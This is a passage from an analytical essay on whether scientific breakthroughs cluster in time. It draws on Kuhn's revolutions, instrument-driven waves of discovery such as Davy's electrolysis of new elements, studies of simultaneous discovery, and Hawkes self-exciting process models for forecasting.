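These measures fit Kuhn's account fairly well. The shift towards youth appears among theorists and experimentalists separately, so the boom in theory doesn't fully explain it. But the changes lasted for decades and the peaks have wide uncertainty intervals, so the measures can't confirm a burst in 1925–1928. They look more like a temporary change in how physicists worked, with the famous run of discoveries in the middle.

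These measures would not have given much warning either. Three of the five peaks come in the 1930s, after the main discoveries. The peaks for work done by age 30 and for early doctorates come before 1925, but nobody could have calculated either measure at the time without knowing who would later win a Nobel prize. A version of the citation measure that follows individual physicists over their careers peaks in 1920, which is early enough to be interesting, but a forecaster that year would not have known it was the peak.

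### The case that science is cumulative

In *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes*, Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011) conclude that science advances through cascades of every size, from everyday progress to revolutions, whereas Kuhn drew a sharp line between normal science and revolutions. They studied 124 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1990 and 2009. For each year of a laureate's career, they took the papers published so far and divided the citations those papers received in the following years by the citations they had received in the preceding years. A high ratio, which they call a boost, usually followed a landmark paper. The sizes of the boosts roughly followed a power law, in which large boosts are rarer than small ones but no size is typical.

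If that is right, any boundary between a revolution and an ordinary advance is partly a matter of choice, and so is the number of revolutions on a list. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. In two of their four versions of the analysis, the boosts covered only a tenfold range, which they warn is too narrow to be confident of a power law. Their main measure also raises yearly citation counts to the fourth power, so a paper whose citations double appears to receive a sixteenfold boost. Finally, citations measure attention, and some of the older papers that gained it had nothing to do with the landmark paper's topic. This suggests that part of the cascade came from the author's new fame.

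*Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (Krauss, 2024) challenges Kuhn more directly. It examines more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel prizes. Krauss found that scientists had abandoned only 1% of them, or seven or eight, far fewer than we would expect if revolutions regularly overthrew earlier science. Scientists had not completely abandoned any major field, or any major method used across fields, such as statistics or chromatography.

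The figure is low partly because of which discoveries are on the list. Nobel committees usually wait until a discovery has been confirmed, and few people compiling major discoveries today would include phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Abandonment is also a very strict test of a revolution. *Revolutionary Science* points out that Einstein showed the limits of Newton's mechanics without destroying it, and that engineers still used it to get astronauts to the moon.

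More importantly for forecasting, whether science is cumulative doesn't determine whether discoveries cluster. Physicists still use everything on the list for 1925–1928, so Krauss's test would count the whole run as cumulative, even though the dates are close together. Discoveries could also overturn one another at evenly spaced intervals. Krauss's result is therefore evidence against Kuhn's account of what happens to old knowledge, but little evidence about whether discoveries cluster.

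Historians raise a different objection, this one about timing. Secord argues in *Against revolutions* that the standard list of scientific revolutions took shape between the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, as scientists promoted their disciplines and educators looked for a story about the modern world. "The Scientific Revolution" of the seventeenth century became a standard chapter title in American textbooks only after the First World War. Earlier writers sometimes called a discovery revolutionary but had no agreed set of named revolutions. A test that uses dates from the later list may therefore find clusters that textbook writers created.

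The best way to distinguish real revolutions from ones that historians imposed in hindsight is to use records that scientists left at the time. Jones and Weinberg's citation measure comes close. It relies on later citations to choose the papers, but the papers' reference lists were written before anyone knew how historians would divide up the period. Established physicists also turned to newer work, so the change did not come only from young people entering the field. This is good evidence that something unusual happened in physics, but it is a single case, chosen because it was already famous. A stronger test would calculate the same measure for many fields without looking at their histories, then check whether its peaks match the revolutions in the textbooks.

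## Do new instruments set off waves of discovery?

Kuhn's revolutions begin with a crisis over ideas, but the physicist Freeman Dyson thought more revolutions came from new tools. In *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, he counted about twenty of these over the last five hundred years, and seven that came from new concepts, including quantum mechanics. His count is a personal judgment, not a dated list, but others have reached similar views. According to Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, Dyson thought the historian Peter Galison had explained the role of tools best, in *Image and Logic* (1997). Galison found a role for tools even in relativity, because Einstein worked in Bern, then a center of clockmaking, and developed the theory through thought experiments about clocks. *The Exploration of the Unknown*, by Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, reports that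 the historian Derek de Solla Price measured the growth of science across disciplines and concluded that most advances follow technical innovation.

Tools can matter this much without producing clusters. If new tools arrived steadily and each yielded discoveries at a constant pace for decades, the discovery dates would look close to random. A tool sets off a wave only if most of its discoveries come soon after it appears.

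### Why the rate should jump and then fall

Imagine a new instrument that brings 20 findings within reach, each with a hazard rate h of 0.2 per year until someone makes it. The expected number of discoveries per year, t years after the instrument arrives, is

20h e^(−ht)

The discovery rate is 4 per year at the start, 1.5 after five years and 0.5 after ten. It falls because each discovery leaves fewer to be made later (depletion).

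In practice some findings are easier than others, which makes the early fall steeper and the tail longer. If ten of the 20 have a hazard rate of 0.5 and the other ten have one of 0.05, researchers will make about 11 discoveries in the first five years and about 5 in the next fifteen, leaving about 4 still to be made.

The jump can also come after a delay, while people learn to use the tool and think of the right problem for it. If engineers keep improving the tool, new findings come within reach as the old ones run out. X-ray crystallography, which uses scattered X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged, seems to have produced a long series of waves rather than just one. Researchers used it to solve the structure of table salt in 1913, to help solve the structure of DNA in 1953, and to solve the structure of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, in 2000.

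In a list of discoveries spanning many years, waves set off by new instruments would look much like the runs that Kuhn's account implies, so a reader could not tell from the dates alone whether a new instrument or a crisis over ideas had started a given wave.

### The chemical elements

The elements are a good test because nobody has to judge which ones are important enough to include. The table shows how many were discovered in each decade of the nineteenth century. It uses the usual discovery dates, except that magnesium, strontium and barium are dated from the year Humphry Davy isolated them. Helium is dated from 1895, when William Ramsay found it on Earth, although astronomers had seen its light in the sun's spectrum in 1868.

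| Decade | New elements | How chemists found them |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1809 | 15 | Eight by analyzing minerals, six by electrolysis, one with potassium |
| 1810–1819 | 4 | Chemical analysis |
| 1820–1829 | 4 | Chemical analysis, and reactions with potassium |
| 1830–1839 | 1 | Chemical separation of rare earths |
| 1840–1849 | 3 | Mostly separation of rare earths |
| 1850–1859 | 0 | |
| 1860–1869 | 4 | Spectroscopy |
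| 1870–1879 | 6 | Spectroscopy and separation of rare earths |
| 1880–1889 | 6 | Mostly the same methods |
| 1890–1899 | 8 | Five noble gases, three radioactive elements |

Alessandro Volta announced the electric battery in 1800. Chemists already suspected that potash, soda and lime contained unknown metals, but could not extract them by heating the compounds with charcoal. In October 1807 Davy passed a strong current through molten potash and obtained potassium. He isolated sodium within days, and calcium, magnesium, strontium and barium by the middle of 1808. Chemists then heated boric acid with potassium to get boron, and later used potassium to isolate silicon and aluminum.

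After these six metals in nine months, electrolysis yielded almost no new elements for decades. Fluorine was an obvious target, but it attacks most equipment, and Henri Moissan did not isolate it by electrolysis until 1886. This resembles the pattern in the invented example, with a delay of seven years, a sudden jump and a long tail.

The ten counts have a mean of 5.1 and a variance-to-mean ratio of 3.5. A Poisson process with a constant rate would produce a ratio at least this high only about three times in 10,000. Without boron and Davy's six metals, the ratio would be 1.6, and one at least that high would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Removing events from the busiest decade is bound to lower the ratio, but this is a large drop for seven elements. Chemists had also recognized the compounds of magnesium, strontium and barium as distinct substances in the eighteenth century. If those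 three elements are dated from then, the ratio is 2.5, and one at least that high would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time.

Electrolysis also accounts for less than half of the fifteen elements discovered in the busiest decade. Eight were found with older methods of analyzing minerals. William Wollaston and Smithson Tennant, who were business partners, found four of those eight in platinum ore between 1802 and 1804. A new material to study, like a new instrument, can evidently set off a small wave of discoveries.

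Spectroscopy fits the pattern less neatly. Around 1860 Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff showed that each element, when heated, gives off its own set of colors. They found cesium in 1860 and rubidium in 1861, and other chemists found thallium in 1861 and indium in 1863. All four show bright lines in a flame. Chemists didn't find the next element, gallium, until 1875, so a forecaster in 1870 might have concluded that the wave was over. But they found twelve elements between 1875 and 1886, most of them with the help of spectroscopy. Many were rare earths, which are so alike that separating them could take hundreds of repeated steps. Dmitri Mendeleev had also used his periodic table, published in 1869, to predict gallium, scandium and germanium.

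The noble gases show the sharpest rise and fall in discoveries. Lord Rayleigh and Ramsay announced argon in 1894, after Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. In 1898 Ramsay and Morris Travers obtained liquid air from a newly invented type of machine. By letting it boil away in stages, they found krypton, neon and xenon in about six weeks. The wave stopped because the air contained no more stable noble gases to find.

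Wilkinson and colleagues mention that Price used the discovery of elements as an example of exponential growth. The nineteenth century does not fit that pattern, since 27 elements were discovered in its first half and 24 in its second.

### New phenomena in the sky

The best-known study of instruments in astronomy is Martin Harwit's *Cosmic Discovery* (1981). Harwit concluded that major discoveries follow major innovations in observing instruments, and that astronomers often had not expected the discoveries. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, he found that discoveries usually peak within five years of the new technology. In 2005 he told *Astronomy* magazine that quasars, X-ray stars and the cosmic microwave background were among the phenomena found as soon as the tools existed.

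The five-year figure comes from discoveries in the 25 years before the book, according to *Mission Concept for the Single Aperture Far-Infrared (SAFIR) Observatory*. Such a short period makes delays look shorter than they are. For example, it could not include a discovery made ten years after a technology introduced in 1976. If new technologies appeared evenly over the 25 years and each then produced discoveries at a constant rate, about 36% of the discoveries in that period would still come within five years of the technology behind them. Harwit's result seems well above this, so it is reasonable evidence of a real early peak, but weaker than it first appears.

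The length of the delay also depends on what counts as the tool. Wilkinson and colleagues list 17 key discoveries in radio astronomy, only six of which came directly from theory. Counted by first date, one came in the 1930s, three in the 1940s, one in the 1950s, six in the 1960s, four in the 1970s, none in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. If the tool is the radio antenna that Karl Jansky used to detect cosmic radio waves in 1933, the peak came about thirty years later. If each more powerful telescope counts as a new tool, the delay could be very short. Jocelyn Bell Burnell, for instance, found pulsars within months of the completion of a new radio array at Cambridge in 1967.

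These counts rise and fall roughly as expected, but with so little data, independent events at a constant rate would vary this much about 10% of the time. Wilkinson and colleagues were also arguing for a new radio telescope, the Square Kilometre Array, and the SAFIR paper argued for an infrared telescope in space. Both teams had a reason to emphasize how often new telescopes lead to discoveries.

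### Tools behind the Nobel prizes

In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) examined the 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022. Of these, 149 (28%) were methods or tools. The table shows the ten that Krauss treats as most important for later prizewinning discoveries.

| Method or tool | Year developed | Developed by |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray diffraction | 1912 | Max von Laue |
| Ultracentrifuge | 1924 | Theodor Svedberg |
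| Modern statistics | 1925 | Ronald Fisher |
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | Ernest Lawrence |
| Electrophoresis | 1930 | Arne Tiselius |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | Ernst Ruska |
| Partition chromatography | 1941 | Archer Martin and Richard Synge |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer | 1946 | Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell |
| Maser, followed by the laser | 1954 | Charles Townes |
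| Polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA | 1985 | Kary Mullis |

Each of the ten tools on Krauss's list led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries, and Krauss credits PCR with ten major discoveries. The list is not a strict ranking, though. Fisher's statistics never won a prize, and Krauss included PCR partly as a recent example while leaving out the 1911 particle detector, a borderline case.

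These results show that some tools are very productive, but not that their discoveries came in waves, since four prizes could come in five years or be spread over seventy. *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (Krauss, 2026), which covers more than 750 major discoveries, is more useful on timing. It reports that the average gap between a new tool and a major discovery fell from 30 years in the 1800s to 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half, and 6 most recently.

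If delays follow the simple decay model with a 10-year average, about half of a tool's discoveries will come within seven years and nearly two-thirds within ten. But Krauss's classification of discoveries may make the link look closer than it is. In *Discovery tools*, a discovery counts as relying on a new tool only if the tool was recently developed and this was its first use on the problem. A similar rule in the larger study would exclude many long delays.

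Krauss also applies the argument to lucky finds. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) reports that about one in six major discoveries involved serendipity, usually soon after a new tool made the observation possible. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, found X-rays by accident, but other physicists had the same kind of discharge tube and could have found them too. If this is right, forecasters can expect unplanned discoveries soon after a new tool appears, even if they can't predict what those discoveries will be.

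The tools themselves may cluster in time. Five of the ten appeared between 1924 and 1933. If ten tools appeared at random times between 1901 and 1990, there would be about a 9% chance that some ten-year stretch contained at least five, so this could easily be luck. However, some of the tools are directly linked. Tiselius was Svedberg's doctoral student and developed electrophoresis to get around the limits of the ultracentrifuge. Synge later spent a year working with Tiselius.

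### Forgotten tools and tools made to order

The main weakness of this evidence is that it begins with successes. Prize lists include the tools that worked, and researchers trace later discoveries back to those tools. Krauss acknowledges that many early methods are not useful enough to survive, and that we see only the ones that reach publication.

The search for new elements shows what such lists leave out. Around 1930 the American physicist Fred Allison developed a "magneto-optic" method and reported that he had used it to find elements 85 and 87. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect, and the discoveries turned out to be false. The list of elements is complete, so it avoids the bias of prize lists. But historians discuss electrolysis and spectroscopy because they worked, while few people have heard of Allison's method.

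Measuring how often a new tool sets off a wave of discovery would require a list of new tools compiled before anyone knew what they would lead to. A comparison with ordinary research would also help. Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, studied 761 major discoveries, of which 533 had won Nobel prizes and 228 came from seven books listing the greatest scientists and discoveries. All of them relied on sophisticated methods or instruments, but that category includes mathematics and statistics, and most ordinary papers would qualify too.

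Demand is another possible explanation. People who badly want to find something may build the tool for it, and might soon have found it another way. For example, physicists built the LIGO detectors to find gravitational waves, and succeeded in 2015. Most of the inventors on Krauss's list were also trying to overcome a limit they had met in an existing tool.

In astronomy, demand is a much less convincing explanation. *Astronomical technology* (2017) notes that astronomers adopted the telescope, photography, computers and digital light sensors from other fields. According to *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation*, Dutch lens makers invented the microscope and the telescope for purposes unrelated to science. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the builders of the Jodrell Bank radio telescope wanted to study meteor trails, and the builders of Arecibo wanted to study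 the upper atmosphere. Nobody expected the discoveries later made with these telescopes, so demand for them could not have motivated the builders. Similarly, the battery was later used to isolate potassium, but Volta did not build it for that purpose.

Whether the tool causes the discoveries matters less for forecasting. If demand produces both, forecasters can still use the tool to predict the discoveries, as long as the tool comes first.

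### What a forecaster gains from seeing the tool

Forecasters who know about a new instrument can raise their forecast before the first discovery, whereas with only the dates of past discoveries they can't detect a wave until it has begun. How far to raise the forecast depends on how often such instruments succeed.

Suppose a field averages two breakthroughs per decade, and one new tool in five sets off a wave of ten more within a decade. After a new tool appears, the forecast for the next decade should be 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 4 breakthroughs. If only one tool in a hundred sets off such a wave, the forecast would be 2.1.

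For new methods in general, the lower figure is probably more realistic. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a computer classifier on more than 3 million papers and found that the share mainly contributing a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. With so many new methods, the arrival of one more is little help in forecasting discoveries. Krauss writes in *Discovery tools* that a major new tool makes "the likelihood of new discoveries" rise sharply, but people often call a tool major because of the discoveries it has already led to.

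A forecaster therefore needs a way to pick out promising tools in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest looking for at least a tenfold improvement in some capability, such as sensitivity or resolution. Engineers can measure such an improvement before the tool leads to any discovery. This test would miss some important tools, though, and many are hard to predict. Most of the ten on Krauss's list cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, and most of their inventors were not well known at the time.

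Knowing about the tool also helps predict how many more discoveries will follow once the first ones arrive. Davy isolated six metals in nine months, and someone who knew only the dates might have expected many more. A chemist who listed the remaining substances that seemed to contain unknown metals would have found only a few, and Davy had already tried some of them without success. But if the tool is improving quickly, as AI is in mathematics, a count of what it can reach today will soon be out of date.

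In many fields nobody has such a list, but the number of repeated discoveries can give a rough idea of how much remains. If two unrelated kinds of instrument have each revealed ten phenomena, and two phenomena are on both lists, then each instrument has probably found about a fifth of the total. That suggests about 50 phenomena in all, of which astronomers have seen 18, or 36%. Harwit used similar reasoning, along with an estimate of how much of the observable range astronomers had explored. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, this suggested that astronomers had already seen perhaps 30% to 40% of the major phenomena they would ever find. Wilkinson and colleagues doubted the figure, with good reason, because conspicuous phenomena are likely to turn up with both kinds of instrument. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what remains too small.

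## What does simultaneous discovery say about timing?

Researchers who have the same new tool or know the same earlier results sometimes make the same discovery independently. Sociologists call this multiple discovery, and each case a multiple. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection before a joint announcement in 1858. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes possible once enough of the tools and results it depends on exist.

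The close dates are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Once the first discoverer publishes, almost nobody can make the discovery independently, so the second usually has to finish before the news arrives. The dates would therefore be close together even if the discovery had been possible for centuries. It is more informative to ask how often multiples occur. If other groups have a combined hazard rate of h per year, and the news takes d years to reach them, the chance that one of them makes the discovery in the meantime is

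1 − e^(−hd)

With h = 0.1 per year and a delay of one year, this is about 10%. But at that hazard rate, a discovery has less than a 1% chance of remaining unmade for fifty years. So if problems that have been open for decades often have two independent solvers, their hazard rates must have been much lower for most of that time and risen shortly before the solution.

In a few cases, news of a discovery did not stop others from making it again. Gregor Mendel presented the laws of heredity in 1865, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results within a few months of one another. If the rate of discovery had been steady, three such publications so close together would have been very unlikely.

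### From a list of 148 to a general rule

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took the cases from histories of science and technology. They argued that existing knowledge largely determines what people invent. For example, they thought it highly probable that somebody would combine the boat and the steam engine once both existed.

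About 105 of the entries give a firm date for every discoverer. In almost half of these, the first and last dates are at most a year apart, but in more than a quarter they are over ten years apart. One theorem about hexagons is credited to Pascal in 1639 and to Bessel in 1820, and such widely separated dates are little help in working out when the discovery became possible.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples. Singletons, the discoveries made only once, are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many results unpublished that other scientists later rediscovered. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence that singletons are discoveries others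 would have made if someone had not made them first.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He added that people had independently rediscovered this idea for centuries.

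Almost any singleton can count as a forestalled multiple, so counting those doesn't show how common independent discovery is. Lists of multiples don't show it either, because they leave out singletons. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project, which suggests a chance of about 2.5% over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they solve in a shared database, usually before publication, and about 2.9% of these proteins had independent discoverers. The share among US patents was about 0.02%, judging by formal disputes over who invented something first.

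If a typical discovery has a 2–3% chance per year of being made by someone else, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years is 54–67%, so rediscovery in that time is far from inevitable. Clancy also describes two periods when politics cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, the topics of papers from the two sides drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but the Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

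Important discoveries are probably more likely to be made by someone else soon. Economists can use the database of proteins to estimate, before anyone has solved a structure, how many citations it will attract, and far more groups work on the structures expected to attract more. The most popular cluster of related proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. If an important discovery has a 10% chance per year of being made by someone else, the chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years falls to 12%. Merton's rule may therefore be roughly right for problems that many people already consider important, but wrong for most of science.

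### How many people make each discovery

Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to blindfolded people reaching for apples in a tree. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples will get no hands, 368 will get one, and 264 will get two or more. Several people can therefore reach for the same apple by chance, even if it is no riper than the rest.

Simonton developed this into a model of multiple discovery in the late 1970s. In the model, many researchers attempt each discovery, each with a small chance of success. The chance that exactly k of them succeed is then roughly the Poisson probability, μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!, where μ is now the average number of discoverers per potential discovery. A list of multiples includes only discoveries with k ≥ 2, but the proportions of pairs, triples and larger groups are enough to estimate μ. The table compares the model with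 Merton's 264 multiples and with 579 that Simonton collected, using the best-fitting μ for each list, to one decimal place.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Model with μ = 1.4 | Simonton's list | Model with μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 51 | 73 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 17 | 26 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The model fits Simonton's list well. With μ = 0.8, 45% of potential discoveries would have no discoverer, 36% would have one and 19% would have more. Simonton concluded that chance explains much of what historians had credited to the *zeitgeist*, or spirit of the age. If ten people worked on each problem and conditions at the time gave each a 90% chance of success, most discoveries would have about nine discoverers, but most entries on the lists have only two. In a later book, Simonton still treated chance as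 the primary cause, with the zeitgeist, logic and genius helping or limiting it.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Simonton later simulated six versions of the process, some of which let researchers hear of each other's successes or run out of discoveries to make. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they gave different estimates of how many potential discoveries are never made. A good fit therefore can't show which process is at work, and the 45% figure is little more than a guess.

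A single value of μ also can't match both the lists and the direct counts. With μ = 0.8, about 35% of discoveries would be multiples, compared with 2–3% in the counts of papers and projects. Lowering μ to 0.05 would give the right share, but only one triple for every sixty pairs, whereas Simonton's list has about fourteen for every sixty. Historians may notice a discovery more readily when more people claim it, which would account for some of the difference. The rest probably arises because μ varies between problems, with most attracting almost nobody and a few attracting many people.

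Simonton's use of the Poisson distribution is easy to confuse with the Poisson process. His model describes the number of discoverers per discovery, while a test for clustering uses the number of discoveries per year. His table would look the same if all 579 discoveries on his list had come in a single decade.

### Multiples among 40 million papers

Simonton and Merton had to find their cases by hand. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles instead. They used the disruption index, which they interpret as a measure of how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference in later work. Their approximation for it is

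D ≈ d / (1 + 2.5R)

Here d is the share of citing papers that do not cite the paper's references minus the share that do, and R is the number of citations to the top reference divided by the number to the paper. Li and colleagues treat two papers that displace the same top reference as solutions to the same problem. In their example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper about the limits of formal proof.

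Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those with the same top reference. Group sizes had a long tail, with more large groups than a Poisson model predicts. They found the same long tail in Merton's list, in 880 cases from the protein database, and in 1,434 cases that they attribute to Simonton. In the table above, Merton's list also clearly has more large groups than a Poisson model predicts, but Simonton's 579 cases do not.

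Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. The long tail doesn't establish that, because it could also arise if a few popular problems have many solvers and most have one or none. The tail is consistent with the evidence that μ varies a lot between problems.

Their method of finding multiples also misses some. With d = 0.5, a paper needs about 1.7 times as many citations as its top reference to get a D above 0.2, so the method will often miss a discoverer whose paper got less attention than a rival's. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* describes another reason many real multiples are missed, which is that papers reporting the same discovery can lower each other's D by citing each other. In 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in one issue of a journal, and cited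 each other. Those two citations lowered one paper's D from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11.

There are probably false matches too. Two papers can displace the same classic even if they solve different problems or appear decades apart. Li and colleagues report that a disruptive paper and its top reference share a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for papers paired at random. But ordinary papers also mostly cite work in their own field, so the comparison with random pairs is a weak test.

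### When are two discoveries the same?

One example in *Is Science Inevitable?* is the double helix, which the paper says Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data, so the two pairs were hardly independent. Historians have similar doubts about the rediscovery of Mendel's laws. They question how well Tschermak understood the laws and whether de Vries worked them out before reading Mendel.

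In other cases the discoverers were independent but did not discover quite the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas listed five discoverers of the conservation of energy in the 1840s. Kuhn argued in 1959 that its pioneers had rarely said the same thing at the time, and that their ideas became one discovery only in hindsight. Ogburn and Thomas themselves called unequal contributions the most serious difficulty in making their list. They left out the circulation of the blood because the two candidates had contributed such different amounts.

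A broad label such as "the telescope" will produce more multiples than a precise description of one design. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a rediscovery only if someone reaches the same result by the same method, and still finds that almost everything it examines was discovered at least twice. Independence can be just as hard to define. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) counts six to twelve fields that arrived at similar mathematics on their own, depending on how strictly independence is defined. In one of the cases it counts with qualifications, neuroscientists had cited the physicist Per Bak.

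*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs* uses a second method, which pairs papers from the same year that later researchers used in the most similar way. Of 80 highly cited physics papers identified this way and checked by hand, 34 were independent multiples, judging by their own text or citations. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and the remaining 16 were not multiples. Counting all 80 as independent multiples would have more than doubled the total.

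Fast communication makes multiples rarer. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applied a similar method to papers from a leading AI conference and found multiples to be about a tenth as common as in physics. One possible reason is that AI researchers post their results online so quickly that rivals cite them instead of finishing the same work themselves. In the formula at the start of this section, with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, cutting the delay from a year to a month lowers the chance of a second discoverer from about 10% to under 1%, even though the discovery is just as ripe.

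### What a forecaster can do with convergence

A multiple can be identified only after the discovery has been made, so a forecaster has to look for groups converging on an unsolved problem. The protein data suggest this is possible, since researchers crowd around structures whose importance they can see in advance. More groups also make a solution more likely. If each group has an independent 5% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 23%.

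When several groups choose the same problem, their choice helps forecast whether it will soon be solved. As an invented example, suppose that one open problem in ten is ripe, with a 25% chance of being solved in the next year, and that the rest have a 2% chance. A problem picked at random then has about a 4% chance of being solved in that year. If several groups converge on 60% of ripe problems but only 10% of the others, a problem they converge on has a 40% chance of being ripe, and its chance of being solved in that year rises to about 11%. The groups' choice is therefore useful for forecasting even though most of the problems they converge on in this example are not ripe.

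*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that simultaneous discovery is becoming more predictable because computer models can now map how close ideas are to one another. Its examples include calculus and the machine-learning designs that several laboratories produced at nearly the same time after a long dormant period. But these examples were picked in hindsight, so they can't show how many false alarms such a map would raise.

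Many people can also take up a problem for reasons unrelated to whether it is ready to be solved. In 1908 a German industrialist's bequest created a large cash prize for a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hundreds of people sent in attempts within a year, but Andrew Wiles did not complete a proof until 1994. Groups that are getting partial results, especially by different routes, are therefore a better guide for forecasters than the number of people who say they are working on the problem. When several such groups converge at once, it is a usable sign that the chance of a solution in any given year has risen.

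## Does one breakthrough cause the next, or do both have the same cause?

A new instrument can start a run of discoveries even if none of them depends on another. Davy used the battery to isolate potassium and then sodium, but he could have isolated sodium without isolating potassium first, so the battery was a shared cause of both discoveries. In self-excitation, one discovery leads to others, as when chemists later used potassium to isolate three more elements.

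The difference matters to research funders. If discoveries trigger others, a funder who pays for one can expect more to follow. If a cluster comes from a shared cause, such as a new instrument, one extra discovery won't lead to others, and the funder would do better to pay for the next instrument. The dates of discoveries are often not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Discoveries that trigger discoveries

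The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced the standard model of self-excitation in 1971. Researchers now use it for earthquakes, crime and infectious disease, according to Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*. In a Hawkes process, the hazard rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + n Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where λ₀ is a constant background rate that produces spontaneous events, and the sum runs over the dates tᵢ of all past events. The function φ describes how an event's effect is spread over time. Its total is 1, so n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. This number is the branching ratio.

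Suppose the background rate is 0.1 per year, n is 0.5, and the effect of each event fades exponentially, with an average delay of two years. The first event raises the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.35 per year. If no other event occurs, the rate falls to about 0.19 after two years and keeps falling towards 0.1.

Triggered events can trigger others in turn. One spontaneous event leads to n events on average, those lead to n² more, and so on. Including the first event, the total is

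1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

With n = 0.5, each spontaneous event accounts for two events on average, including itself, so the long-run rate is 0.2 per year. In general, a fraction n of all events are triggered.

The table shows how the size of a run depends on n, assuming the number of events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution.

| Branching ratio n | Average events per run | Runs that end with the first event | Runs of ten or more |
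|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 19% |

As n approaches 1, the average run size grows without limit, mostly because a few runs become enormous. At n = 1, 37% of runs still end with the first event, but the sizes of large runs follow a power law, as Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021) explain in *Percolation theory of self-exciting temporal processes*. Above 1, some runs never end, and the rate of events grows without limit. In science, such a run would have to slow down once the discoveries within reach ran out.

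In this model, when n = 0.8, about one run in eight reaches ten discoveries by chance. The discovery that starts such a run is no different from any other, though historians will probably look for something special about it.

Weaker self-excitation can be hard to detect. *Bursting transition in a linear self-exciting point process* (Onaga and Shinomoto, 2014) examines two standard methods for estimating a changing rate from a single series of events. If n is below about 0.29, both methods estimate a constant rate, even though more than a quarter of the events may be triggered by earlier ones. Fitting the Hawkes model directly can detect smaller values of n, but only with enough events. Onaga and Shinomoto used simulated series of 500,000 events, while lists of basic innovations have a few hundred.

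### Rates that change for outside reasons

In the shared-cause model, the rate of breakthroughs varies over time, and breakthroughs are independent of one another once the rate is known. Statisticians call this a Cox process. A new instrument might raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per year for a decade, after which it falls back to 0.1. A forecaster who sees four breakthroughs in five years should still expect more of them than usual, because the run suggests that the rate is high, even though the breakthroughs did not cause the high rate.

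In 1943 the mathematician William Feller showed that true contagion, in which one event makes others more likely, can closely resemble apparent contagion, in which events cluster only because the underlying rates differ. According to Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, he pointed out that two earlier teams had started from these opposite assumptions and arrived at the same distribution.

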